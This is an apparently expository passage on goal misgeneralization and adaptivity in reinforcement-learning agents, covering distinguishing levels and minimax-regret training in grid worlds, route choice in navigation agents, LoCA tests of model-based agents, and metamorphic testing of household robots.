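The cheese maze had a clear test for whether a level could reveal the wrong goal: the paths to the cheese and to the corner had to diverge. The 2025 paper gives a general definition. Let U_θ(π) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and let Ũ_θ(π) be its expected return under the proxy goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal:

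argmax Ũ_θ ⊆ argmax U_θ

A level is *distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best intended return by more than some constant C ≥ 0.

The definition requires only one such policy, because a proxy goal can leave some behaviour open. Suppose the proxy goal is to reach the corner and the cheese is elsewhere. One mouse goes to the corner and stays there, while another goes to the corner and then happens to wander over to the cheese. Both fully achieve the proxy goal, but only the first never reaches the cheese. Training in this level can penalise the first mouse's behaviour, whereas training in a non-distinguishing level can never penalise a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly.

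Levels where the mouse cannot reach the cheese are also non-distinguishing, since every policy scores zero, but they lower the highest possible success rate. In the researchers' version of the cheese maze, walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of levels when it is in the corner, but in only about 7% when it is placed randomly. An optimal mouse would therefore succeed in about 82% of levels with the cheese in the corner and 93% with random placement. A mouse whose success rate stayed at 82% after the cheese moved would be failing in some levels that it could have solved. Regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable level is zero, so the level adds no regret.

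### Why ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels. It never finds the exact best policy, so the researchers allow a tolerance ε and count any policy as near-optimal if its average is within ε of the best. Their first theorem concerns what such a policy may do elsewhere. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in use, with all returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, then there is a policy π with

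U_train(π) ≥ max U_train − ε

that is optimal for the proxy goal in use, and for which

U_use(π) < max U_use − βC

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.02. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best. That is within the tolerance, so training may stop there. If 90% of the levels in deployment are distinguishing and the agent loses more than 0.5 in each, its average return there is more than 0.45 below the best.

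The same calculation gives a worse result for a proxy goal that only wastes time. The key-gathering agent in the table lost 0.116 out of a possible 3, or about 0.039 after scaling. If it lost that much in every distinguishing level, such levels could make up about half of the training mix before its average fell more than 0.02 below the best. Ordinary training would then provide only a weak signal for correcting the habit, even if the agent met such levels constantly.

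The theorem shows only that a bad policy can be near-optimal in training, not that training will produce one. Nobody sets or measures ε directly, but it represents the limits of a finite training run, so longer training should make it smaller.

### Training against the worst level

The alternative objective is *minimax regret*, which judges a policy by the mix of levels in which its regret is largest. One can picture a game between the agent and an *adversary*, a program that chooses levels to make the agent's regret as large as possible. The agent's task is to minimise

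max over Λ of Regret_Λ(π)

where Λ is a distribution over levels and Regret_Λ is the average regret under it. According to the second theorem, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, then

U_use(π) ≥ max U_use − ε

for any mix of those levels in use, however different from the training mix.

The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. One policy can then be optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε under every distribution, including the one in use. In the example with 1% of distinguishing levels, the proxy policy passed because its average regret was at most 0.01. But its regret is close to 1 in a level where it misses the cheese, and the adversary can choose that level every time, so the policy fails a tolerance of 0.02. The guarantee only limits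 lost return, so a policy that meets it could still have a habit that lowers return by less than ε in every level.

The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see everything that matters. In the two identical-looking T-mazes that Beukman and colleagues described, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 1. If those mazes are among the available levels, a policy can also have a regret of 1 in mazes the agent sees fully and still be minimax. Beukman and colleagues point out that this can halt learning, because once the agent meets that bound on every level, the adversary chooses only levels where regret cannot fall further.

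The researchers also had the adversary choose the levels with the lowest *return*, which needs no estimate of the best policy. Impossible levels have zero regret but the lowest possible return, so the adversary filled its store with them. They made up about 80% of the total for most training mixes, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

### How rare distinguishing levels can be

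The researchers tested both objectives in three grid worlds. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and touching either one ends the episode. In their version of Keys and Chests, most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

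With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the training mix in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels had made a large difference.

A 1% share can amount to thousands of levels. In Cheese in the Corner, each round of 32,768 steps used 256 newly generated levels, so a full run of 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million levels. About 16,000 of them came from the generator that placed the cheese at random, and the mouse still learned to head for the corner.

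These thresholds depend on the set-up. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to bias the agent towards the dish. With a single copy of each, even ordinary training coped fairly well with small shares of distinguishing levels, and extra copies of the dish's position made the agent much more prone to pursue the dish. The 1% figure therefore applies to one input format and should not be used as a rule for how many distinguishing levels a training set needs.

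For the minimax objective, they used *unsupervised environment design*, a family of methods in which a program adapts the training levels to the agent. The simpler of their two methods, robust prioritized level replay, maintains a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it generates new levels and estimates the agent's regret in them without training on them. In the others, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. It keeps only levels with high estimated regret. The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and keeps the edited levels if their estimated regret is high.

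In most cases these methods selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the training mix, and the agents learned the intended goal even when such levels were too rare for ordinary training to succeed. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels in the mix were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret from a solver worked in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. The other combinations each failed below some share, as expected, because a method cannot replay a kind of level it has hardly ever encountered.

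The regret-based runs took roughly twice as long because estimating regret requires extra episodes, but the extra computing time does not seem to explain their advantage. Extending ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1,500 million steps helped only a little. At a share of 0.1%, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower shares, it still did worse than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million steps.

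### When the best return so far is a poor guide

Outside small worlds, a solver like the one for Keys and Chests is rarely available. The researchers therefore compared its exact values with an estimate that needs no solver:

estimated regret = highest return the agent has ever had in this level − its current average return there

This worked reasonably well in the two cheese worlds. The agent's actions are partly random, so it sometimes reaches the cheese by chance, and one such episode is enough to estimate the return available in the level.

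In Keys and Chests, a high return requires several correct steps in a row, and the distinguishing mazes have only three chests that an agent could open by chance. Suppose an agent chases keys in such a maze and opens exactly one chest in every episode. Its best and average returns are both about 1, so its estimated regret is about 0, while a solver would give nearly 2. In a maze with ten chests, the same agent opens one chest in some episodes and three in others, so its estimated regret is about 1. The store therefore keeps the ten-chest maze and drops the three-chest maze, which would have exposed the key-chasing.

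That case is simplified, but it fits the results. With this estimate, the adversary did not favour distinguishing mazes in Keys and Chests, and ACCEL did worse there than ordinary training. ACCEL's edits seem to have worsened the problem by producing more levels like those it had overrated. The same method succeeded with the solver's values.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found a similar weakness in a simulated robot navigation task. They compared the agent's success rate with two common regret estimates on 2,500 levels, evenly spread from those it never solved to those it always solved. One estimate, based on the best return so far, rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels the agent could already solve. They suspect that the agent, which sees only distance readings, is bad at predicting its own return, and both estimates rely on those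 predictions. Exact regret worked well in settings where they could compute it.

Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels by p(1 − p) instead, where p is the agent's success rate in the level. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails or always succeeds. The method beat the regret estimates in their navigation tasks, but it looks unsuitable for finding wrong goals. A mouse that always runs to the corner fails every time in levels where the cheese is not on its path, and an agent that opens every chest but takes a wasteful route succeeds every time, so both kinds of level would score zero. An agent that follows its habit only some of the time would still get some useful levels, and nobody appears to have tested the method on goal misgeneralization.

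*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer estimate. It is meant to identify episodes that went worse than they should have. At each step of an episode, it adds the reward so far to the agent's own prediction of the reward still to come. If this total is 2.5 at some point and the agent ends up with 1, the agent apparently could have got 2.5 and lost 1.5. If the world has no randomness and the predictions are accurate, the best policy could get at least the highest such total. The estimate therefore doesn't require an episode in which everything went right.

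They tested it in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal and the agent has to fetch a key first, a layout that is rare among randomly generated mazes. Level replay performed extremely poorly there with the two older estimates and much better with the new one. However, the agents failed in these mazes because they lacked skill, and two features of the method could make it less effective when an agent has learned a wrong goal. First, it relies on the agent's predictions, and the CoinRun agent's predictions were highest at the wall. Second, it gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid wasting time on impossible ones. Levels that the agent always fails because of its habit would also score zero.

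### Plotting the cheese and counting the keys

An average over distinguishing levels can still hide where an agent fails. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers made 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. They then coloured each square of the maze by the mouse's average return when the cheese was there.

The resulting maps show the cheese positions at which the mouse behaves as intended. The mouse generally did well at a larger share of positions when training included more distinguishing levels or used a more advanced method. Some maps also have blind spots, meaning isolated positions where an otherwise reliable mouse fails. If a mouse fails at 6 of 122 positions, its success rate is still 95%, and only the map shows whether those 6 are scattered or all in one passage. Only the cheese position changes between versions, so it must cause the difference in outcome.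 However, each map covers one wall layout and one training run, so a particular blind spot may not recur in another run.

A low return on distinguishing levels could also mean that the agent had become incompetent. To check, the researchers also reported the return on non-distinguishing levels, which was high for nearly all the agents, and the *proxy return*, the score the agent would have received if the proxy goal had been the real one. They never used the proxy return in training. As the true return on distinguishing levels fell, the proxy return rose, so the mice that missed the cheese were mostly reaching the corner or the dish. If both the true and proxy returns had been low, a loss of skill would have been the likelier explanation.

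The proxy goal in Keys and Chests is harder to define exactly, so the reported measure is the average number of keys in the agent's inventory. An agent can use at most three keys in a maze with three chests, so one that carries more is probably putting too much effort into collecting them. The count is a rough measure because the agent picks up any key it walks over, including those on the best route to a chest. A firmer comparison would use two scripted agents, one that takes the best route for keys and one that takes the best route for chests.

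In this game, agents trained only on distinguishing levels (10 keys and 3 chests) earned low returns on ordinary levels (3 keys and 10 chests). Training only on distinguishing levels can therefore fix one weakness but create another.

### What someone has to supply

The regret-based methods need no description of the proxy goal, because the adversary searches for high regret, whatever the cause. But it can find the distinguishing levels only if they are available to it. In these experiments, the researchers made them available: they knew which proxy goals to expect and wrote a separate generator for levels that would expose each one.

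When training included no distinguishing levels, ACCEL's usual edits could not produce any, because they never moved the cheese away from the corner or changed the number of keys. With edits that could do so, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even then. Somebody still had to decide that the cheese's position was worth varying, but the variation need not cover every case. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only within a limited region around the corner, and regret-based training sometimes produced mice that could find it anywhere in the maze, while ordinary training did not.

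If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, changing the training objective cannot help. The researchers suggest other approaches for that case, such as letting the agent ask an expert, which Trinh and colleagues did in CoinRun.

The reward also has to be right in the unusual levels. This is easy in the grid worlds, because the program can detect when the mouse touches the cheese. In practice, people often write and check a reward function with ordinary situations in mind. Suppose the designers had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, because the cheese was always there when they tested the program. Moving the cheese would not expose the mistake, because a mouse that ran to the corner would still have a regret of zero, and a solver would confirm that it had taken the best route.

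## Whether agents change course when a better option appears

In Keys and Chests, an agent can open every chest and still waste most of its time. Researchers have studied this kind of failure more directly with tasks that the agent can always finish, recording which of two options it takes. In one design, a passage opens and gives the agent a shorter route to its target. In another, the better of two destinations loses most of its value, so the agent should switch to the other.

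### A passage that is sometimes open

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a square arena with a corridor along its top edge and an invisible target at the corridor's right-hand end. The agent starts somewhere below the corridor and can always reach the target by going round to the corridor's entrance. A pink wall halfway along the corridor blocks a gap, and when the wall is missing, the agent can take a shorter route through the gap. At the start of each episode, the program removes the wall with probability p, which stays fixed throughout an agent's training.

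The agent observes the distance and colour of the walls along 12 lines of sight. It gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the target within 200 steps, and discounting makes an earlier arrival worth more. The researchers tested frozen copies of each network from 36 points in training, running every copy from the same 50 starting positions, once with the passage open and once with it closed.

When the passage was closed, all the agents quickly became optimal at every value of p. When it was open, agents trained at p = 0.1 used it only about half the time by the end of training, while those trained at p = 0.3 or higher nearly always used it. Agents that used the passage more also finished the open episodes faster, which supports treating the passage as the better option.

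If p is 0.1, 10% of training episodes are open, so an agent that goes the long way round in half of the open episodes makes this mistake in only 5% of training episodes. Its choice accuracy would be about 95% on a test with the same mix as training, but it is 50% on the 50 open episodes, where the agent has a choice to make.

The p = 0.1 agents had encountered the open passage about a third as often as the p = 0.3 agents, so they may simply have had less practice. Liu and Borisyuk think all the agents might become optimal with longer training. Matching agents on the number of open episodes they had seen, instead of total training steps, would show how much of the difference is due to practice.

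The agents' networks give some evidence about whether they noticed the wall. Liu and Borisyuk measured how differently each unit in one layer responded in open and closed episodes. Early in training, agents with low p had the units most sensitive to the wall, presumably because they saw it most often, but they used the passage least. By the end, agents with high p used the passage more and had more sensitive units. So responding to the wall was not enough to make an agent use the passage. The measure is ambiguous, though, because removing the wall opens the passage and also removes the only coloured landmark. A test with a closed white wall would show whether an agent was responding to the opening or to the missing pink.

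### The human test it copies

The experiment is a simplified version of the Dual Solutions Paradigm, a test of human navigation. Experimenters lead people along a fixed route through a maze several times and then ask them to find objects they passed. People can follow the route they know or cut through parts of the maze they have not walked before. If a person often takes new routes, this suggests that they have a mental map of the maze and not just a memorized sequence of turns.

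Low use of shorter routes is harder to interpret. In *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023) analysed a version of the task with 12 landmarks, five rounds of training and 40 trials. One group could reach the goal however they liked, while the other was told to find a shorter route. The second group took shorter routes, so some people in the first group probably could have done so too. In *Stress affects navigation strategies in immersive virtual reality*, people who knew the layout well took shorter routes less often under time pressure, although they presumably still knew it.

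Lancia and colleagues also propose a standard that allows for mental effort. They measure, in bits, how far a person's choices depart from the practised route. If the practised route goes north at a junction, going north again counts as 0 bits. If a person has no practised choice among four directions, picking one counts as log₂ 4 = 2 bits. They calculate the shortest possible route for each total number of bits and compare people's routes with that limit. Lancia and colleagues found that, by this standard, the group told to look for shorter routes chose less well than the other group, even though its routes were shorter.

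This defence of the longer route doesn't work for Liu and Borisyuk's agents. Their networks do the same amount of calculation at every step, so the longer route takes more calculation as well as more time. In *Tracing a Route and Finding a Shortcut*, 50 of 116 people (43%) found one of the two shortest routes after learning a longer one. That is close to the use rate of the p = 0.1 agents, but the similarity doesn't mean much because only the agents had the advantage of practising the shorter route through the open passage.

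### Finding the goal again on a new map

In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents could find a shorter route once they had learned where the goal was. They placed agents in 3D mazes for 1,200 steps at a time. Each time an agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and started again in the same maze, with the goal in the same place. A good agent would search once, remember the location and then go straight there.

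To measure this, the researchers used the ratio of the time an agent needed to find the goal first to the average time it needed afterwards. If it reaches the goal N times, at steps τ₁ to τ_N, the ratio is

(N − 1) × τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁)

An agent that first finds the goal at step 300 and reaches it for the fourth time at step 900 has a ratio of 3 × 300 / 600 = 1.5. A ratio of about 1 means that finding the goal once did not help. But an agent could also get a high ratio by searching badly at first, so the researchers introduced a second measure:

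distance inefficiency = distance travelled after first finding the goal / total length of the shortest paths over the same trips

A value of 1 means the agent took the shortest path every time, and 2 means it travelled twice as far as necessary. The measure is roughly the inverse of the path efficiency in SPL, but it leaves out the first search, which makes it fairer to an agent in an unfamiliar maze. An agent that finds the goal only once gets no value, so an average covers only the episodes in which agents did reasonably well. The shortest paths are also approximate because they are measured along the squares of a grid.

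Dhiman and colleagues tested agents in five stages of increasing difficulty. In the first, the starting point, goal and map were all fixed, and in the second, only the starting point was random. In both, the agents' distance inefficiency was close to 1, meaning they took nearly the shortest path. In the third and fourth stages, the goal was random and the map fixed, with a fixed starting point in one and a random one in the other. Agents returned to the goal faster than they had first found it, but not by the shortest path. In the last stage, agents trained on 1,000 maps took about as long to return to the goal as to find it the first time, and their distance inefficiency was high, even on maps from the training set.

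The results were similar on 100 unseen maps. Rewards rose when the number of training maps increased from 10 to 100, but did not rise further with 500 or 1,000. The researchers suspect that the agents had learned a general way of exploring that worked about equally well on any map. Such an agent keeps finding the goal and earning points without remembering where the goal is, and its average reward alone doesn't show this.

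The agents trained on 1,000 maps then ran through simple mazes with only two paths to the goal. They took the shorter path 50.4% of the time in a square maze and 42.6% in another, no better than chance. In the square maze, they set off in whichever direction they were facing. These results describe one agent design from 2018 and don't show how current agents behave, but the two-path maze is still an easy way to test whether an agent that reaches its goal is choosing its route.

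### A destination that loses its value

The researchers froze the agent's network for the open-passage test, but the agent can still find out during the test episode which route is better. In *Local Change Adaptation*, or LoCA, the agent instead learns during training that one destination has become less valuable, while confined to a small area around that destination. LoCA tests whether the agent then changes its behavior everywhere else.

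The idea comes from experiments on animals. A rat learns to perform an action for food, and the experimenters then let it eat until it no longer wants food. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), they conclude that the rat's behaviour depends on the value of the outcome if it stops performing the action, and that the action has become a habit if it carries on.

Reinforcement learning makes a corresponding distinction between model-based and model-free agents. A *model-based* agent learns to predict the results and rewards of its actions, and uses those predictions to plan. A *model-free* agent learns the value of states or actions directly from experience. When a reward changes, a model-free agent usually has to update its values step by step. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) describes this in a grid world, where an agent has to find the reward and then pass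 the information gradually from each cell to its neighbours. An agent that never leaves one corner of the grid cannot update the values of the other cells this way.

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed LoCA around two destinations, T1 and T2, at opposite ends of an environment. Reaching either one ends the episode. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave.

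| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at T1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward at T2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Where training episodes start | Anywhere | Only in the zone around T1 | Anywhere |

In Phase 1, the agent should go to T1 from almost everywhere. The grid world is 25 squares long. With a discount factor of 0.97, T1's reward of 4 is worth more than T2's reward of 2 unless T1 is at least 23 steps further away, since 0.97²³ is just under one half. In Phase 2, the agent learns that T1's reward has dropped to 1. It gets no confirmation that T2's reward is still 2, but also no evidence that it has changed, so it should now go to T2 from almost everywhere outside the zone.

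The test episodes start roughly halfway between the two destinations. The *top-terminal fraction* is the share of these episodes in which the agent reaches, within a time limit, the destination with the higher reward. In Phase 3 that destination is T2. An agent that still goes to T1 completes every episode but has a top-terminal fraction of 0.

*LoCA regret* measures how much more training the agent needs before it changes course:

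LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the top-terminal fraction in the i-th test of Phase 3, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If researchers test an agent every 1,000 steps and the fraction is 0, then 0.5, then 1 in every later test, its LoCA regret is 1,500 training steps. Despite the name, LoCA regret doesn't measure lost return. An agent that already goes to T2 at the start of Phase 3 has a LoCA regret of 0.

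### Learning fast and adapting fast

Agents that learn equally fast can differ greatly in how they adapt. The table gives results from the grid world, in thousands of training steps. The middle column gives the results of the same formula for agents that learned the final version of the task from scratch.

| Method | Learning from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free (Sarsa) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
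| Model-based, full planning, irrelevant information added | 33.0 | 0 |
| Model-based, predicts 1 step ahead, limited planning | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Model-based, predicts 5 steps ahead, limited planning | 34.5 | 34.8 |

In the second row, van Seijen and colleagues added a random variable that made the number of states five times larger. This slowed the agent's learning to about the speed of the model-free agent's, but the agent still adapted perfectly. An agent that predicted five steps ahead learned from scratch faster than one that predicted a single step, but it adapted about 20 times more slowly. A researcher who chose between these two by learning speed would pick the one that adapts worse.

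The researchers also tested MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a model and uses it to search. At the time, it had the best results on Atari games. They used a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and the car reached T2 by coming almost to rest at the bottom. At its best setting, MuZero had a LoCA regret of about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for the model-free agent. This was better but still well above 0, even though Mountain Car is a simple task. Van Seijen and colleagues did not give PlaNet, another model-based agent, a score because it could not solve the task.

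### What was wrong with LoCA regret

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) criticized LoCA regret in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. Two of them, Harm van Seijen and Sarath Chandar, also co-wrote the original LoCA paper. The metric's value depends on where the test episodes start and how much time the agent gets to reach T2. If actions have random effects, even an optimal agent sometimes ends up at the wrong destination, so its LoCA regret is not 0.

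Their main objection concerns Phase 3, in which the agent trains everywhere again. Almost any learning algorithm that can go to T2 and compare will eventually discover that T2 is better. How fast it does so depends on its model, but also on how it explores and how it represents what it sees. A LoCA regret of 0 therefore shows that the agent used what it learned in Phase 2, but the difference between regrets of 2,000 and 7,000 is hard to interpret.

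Wan and colleagues replaced LoCA regret with a yes-or-no test. They start test episodes anywhere in the environment and compare the agent's average return with that of an optimal policy. An agent is *adaptive* if it gets close to the optimal return in Phase 1 and, after enough training, in Phase 2. If it does well only in Phase 1, it is non-adaptive. If it never does well in Phase 1, they draw no conclusion. The test avoids most of the problems with LoCA regret, but it doesn't measure how quickly an agent adapts, and researchers still have to decide what counts as close and how much training is enough.

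Average return can also rank non-adaptive agents misleadingly. In a grid world with random moves, a model-free agent got a higher return in Phase 2 than two of the model-based agents, although it had not adapted at all and was still going to T1 for 1 point. The two model-based agents had stopped going straight to T1 but had not learned to go to T2, so they mostly moved back and forth and got nothing. Measuring which destination each agent reached, as with the top-terminal fraction, shows this difference.

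### Why good models were not enough

A third model-based agent in the same experiment did adapt. The three agents differed only slightly and had learned about equally fast in Phase 1. The successful agent predicted one step ahead and used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states. One of the others updated only the state it was currently in. In Phase 2 that agent was always near T1, so the values of states farther away did not change. Wan and colleagues think this partly explains MuZero's poor result.

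The remaining agent predicted two steps ahead. The result of two steps depends on the agent's action after the first, and this agent had learned its predictions while heading for T1. Its model therefore reflected its old behaviour, and the agent had no chance in Phase 2 to correct this outside the zone.

Wan and colleagues tested two neural-network agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated arm that has to move its tip to one of two targets. Both agents learn a model of the world from images, which they train on samples of past experience stored in a *replay buffer*. Neither adapted when the reward at one target, T1, was lowered. When the agents kept their old experience, it still contained many visits to T1 with the earlier reward of 4, so DreamerV2's model overestimated the new reward. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the time of the change and refilled it with random behaviour,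 the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. A simpler agent with a linear model did adapt in another task, Mountain Car, once the researchers had it plan from states it had visited.

### Forgetting only what has changed

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, kept old experience that was still correct by changing which items the buffer deletes. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest item when it is full, whereas theirs deletes the oldest item in the neighbourhood of the new one. When the agent visits T1 again, new experience of T1 gradually replaces the old, and its experience of T2 stays in the buffer.

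The agent has to learn which states are neighbours. During an initial period of random movement, a separate network learns to give similar codes to states that are one action apart and different codes to states that are not. The researchers then keep this network fixed and treat two states as neighbours if their codes are close enough.

With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler neural-network agent all adapted. DreamerV2 adapted because the new buffer lowered the reward it predicted at T1 in Phase 2. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted about 2.5, more than the 2 available at T2, so T1 still looked better. With the new buffer, it predicted about 1. The new buffer was also much smaller, holding about 30,000 items in Mountain Car, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary one.

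In a small grid world, the agent with either of the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the optimal return early in Phase 2, because its buffer held enough new experience of T1 and enough old experience of everything else. Its return later fell as it forgot the rest of the grid. Someone who tested the agent only once, early in Phase 2, would have classed it as adaptive.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as an analytical tool and not a benchmark, since it isolates one ability and does not test others such as exploration. Their results cover only changes in reward, in environments that are easy to explore. The simulated arm needs about 25 actions to reach a target, and they do not assume that the method would work for tasks that require planning much further ahead. If a change blocked a path, states that were neighbours might stop being neighbours, so the network that identifies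 neighbours would have to keep learning.

### Later agents

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) split the model itself into parts in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agent groups states by the reward they give and keeps a separate reward predictor for each group. When a reward doesn't fit a group, the agent deletes that group's stored experience and retrains only that group's predictor. PlaNet and Dreamer agents built this way adapted faster than those with the 2023 buffer. They were faster in two harder versions of LoCA too, one with noisy rewards and one in which the zone around T1 also became slippery.

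This method suits LoCA particularly well because the agents consistently formed three groups, one for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else, and the change in Phase 2 affected exactly one of them. A change that affected parts of several groups would be a harder test.

Deleting old experience can also be a mistake, though not in LoCA, where the reward at T1 never goes back to 4 and an agent loses nothing by forgetting the old reward. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares permanent changes in how the world responds to actions with changes that come and go. Old experience may stay misleading after a permanent change, but it can become useful again if the earlier conditions return. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) drops its old experience when it detects a change from a rise in its prediction errors,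 but it can't tell from that rise whether the earlier conditions will return.

An agent with an accurate model may still make poor choices. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, on four small grid tasks in sequence, with a buffer that kept everything. The rewards of the old tasks never changed, so this is not a LoCA test. On one task, the average return at the end of training was between 0.25 and 0.51 in three training runs, below the pass mark of 0.6. The part of the agent that chooses actions had lost the skill, although the model could still distinguish rewarded from unrewarded moments in that task as well as before.

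Nijjer then froze the model and tried to restore the skill without new experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning inside the model failed in all three runs. Training the agent to imitate the best of its own imagined attempts succeeded in all three, so the model still contained enough information for the agent to act well. Three runs on small grids are limited evidence, but they suggest that checking an agent's reward predictions, as the LoCA researchers did, can explain only some failures to change course.

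## Household agents that arrive by wasteful routes

In the open-passage and LoCA tests, researchers knew which option was better because they had set up both. A route through a furnished house is harder to judge. If a robot takes 367 steps to reach a toilet, it may have searched badly, or the toilet may have been hard to find. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tried to detect wasteful routes without knowing the best route.

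They define a *non-optimal decision* as a sequence of actions that completes the task when a cheaper sequence would also have completed it. If Θ is the set of all sequences that complete the task in a given environment and C is the cost of a sequence, then a sequence θ in Θ is non-optimal if

C(θ′) < C(θ) for some other θ′ in Θ

A route's efficiency could be measured by time, energy or distance, but the experiments use the number of steps. A "decision" here is a whole route rather than a single choice at a fork, so decision quality is closer to path efficiency than to choice accuracy.

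### Testing without a right answer

Software testers have a similar problem when they don't know what a program's output should be. *Metamorphic testing* avoids it by running the program on two related inputs and checking whether the outputs are consistent. *MetaSpace* (2026) gives the example of a program that computes sines. A tester doesn't need to know the sine of 1.2 to know that it must equal the sine of π − 1.2. If the program gives two different values, it has a fault. The rule that connects the two outputs is a *metamorphic relation*. As *Gimitest* (2026) points out, satisfying such relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, a program that returned 0 for every input would pass the sine test.

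Wu and colleagues start from a *source case*, such as finding a toilet in a particular house. They then make one of four kinds of change, none of which should help the agent, and run the agent again in the resulting *follow-up case*. If the second route has fewer steps, they count the first as non-optimal.

| Change | Why it should not shorten the route | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
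| Forced detour | Going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than the best route from A to C | The agent first heads for a different object, for a quarter as many steps as the source route took |
| Replaced action | If the original sequence was the best, a different action cannot lead to a better one | Halfway through the route, the agent has to take another action, then continues freely |
| Stricter completion condition | Any solution to the stricter task also solves the original | The camera's field of view shrinks to as little as 75% of its normal size |
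| Cosmetic scene change | Materials and lighting do not change which route is shortest | The simulator randomly varies furniture materials and the colour and brightness of the light |

When several versions of a change are possible, a filter picks the one that differs most from the source case. For the detour, it picks the object farthest from the original path. For the replaced action, it uses GPT-4 to choose the action that differs most in meaning.

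In the toilet example, the agent originally wound through several rooms and took 367 steps to reach the target. With an intermediate goal added, the agent took 113 steps. None of the four changes moves a wall or the target, so the actions from the follow-up case should also work in the original house. The 367-step route was therefore non-optimal by the definition, but this doesn't show that the agent could have known about the shorter route.

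### Planners that learned from an all-knowing guide

The tests ran four trained agents, or planners, from *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household interiors. These agents learned by imitating a program that has access to every object's location and follows the shortest path to the target, whereas the agents in the earlier sections learned from reward. At each step, the network learned to predict the program's next action from camera images, the instruction, and its earlier observations and actions. The training data for finding objects covered about 99,000 episodes in 10,000 houses.

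The planner has to search for its target, while the program it imitates does not. Suppose half of all houses have the toilet behind the left door and half behind the right. The program always takes the correct door, so a planner that can't see behind either door learns to take each one half the time. Ehsani and colleagues cite earlier work proving that this "imitation gap" leads to suboptimal behaviour in some settings. Their planners still learned to look into rooms and turn back, which the program never did. Imitating a program that explored before going to the target gave a lower success rate (46.5%) than imitating the one that never searched (57.0%).

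Two of the four planners, DINOv2 and SigLIP, use different networks to process images. SigLIP-Nav trained on more varied navigation instructions, and SigLIP-Det also gets the true positions of objects in its camera images from the simulator.

### How often the second route was shorter

Wu and colleagues applied each relation to 200 source cases and 200 follow-up cases. On average over the four planners, the second route was shorter in 33.6% of pairs with a forced detour, 20.3% with a replaced action, 36.9% with a narrower view and 37.0% with a cosmetic change, for an overall average of 31.9%. The lower rate for replaced actions is unsurprising, since that change comes halfway through the route and the agent can save steps only in the second half.

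The procedure drops a pair if either run fails, so these rates cover only houses where the planner succeeds in both runs. The published percentages for the forced detour are consistent with about 93 of 200 pairs remaining for DINOv2 and about 165 for SigLIP-Det. The planners' violation rates are therefore averages over quite different sets of houses.

The table compares these rates with Ehsani and colleagues' results on finding objects. They report a version of SPL that counts steps instead of distance. Dividing it by the success rate gives the average efficiency on completed tasks.

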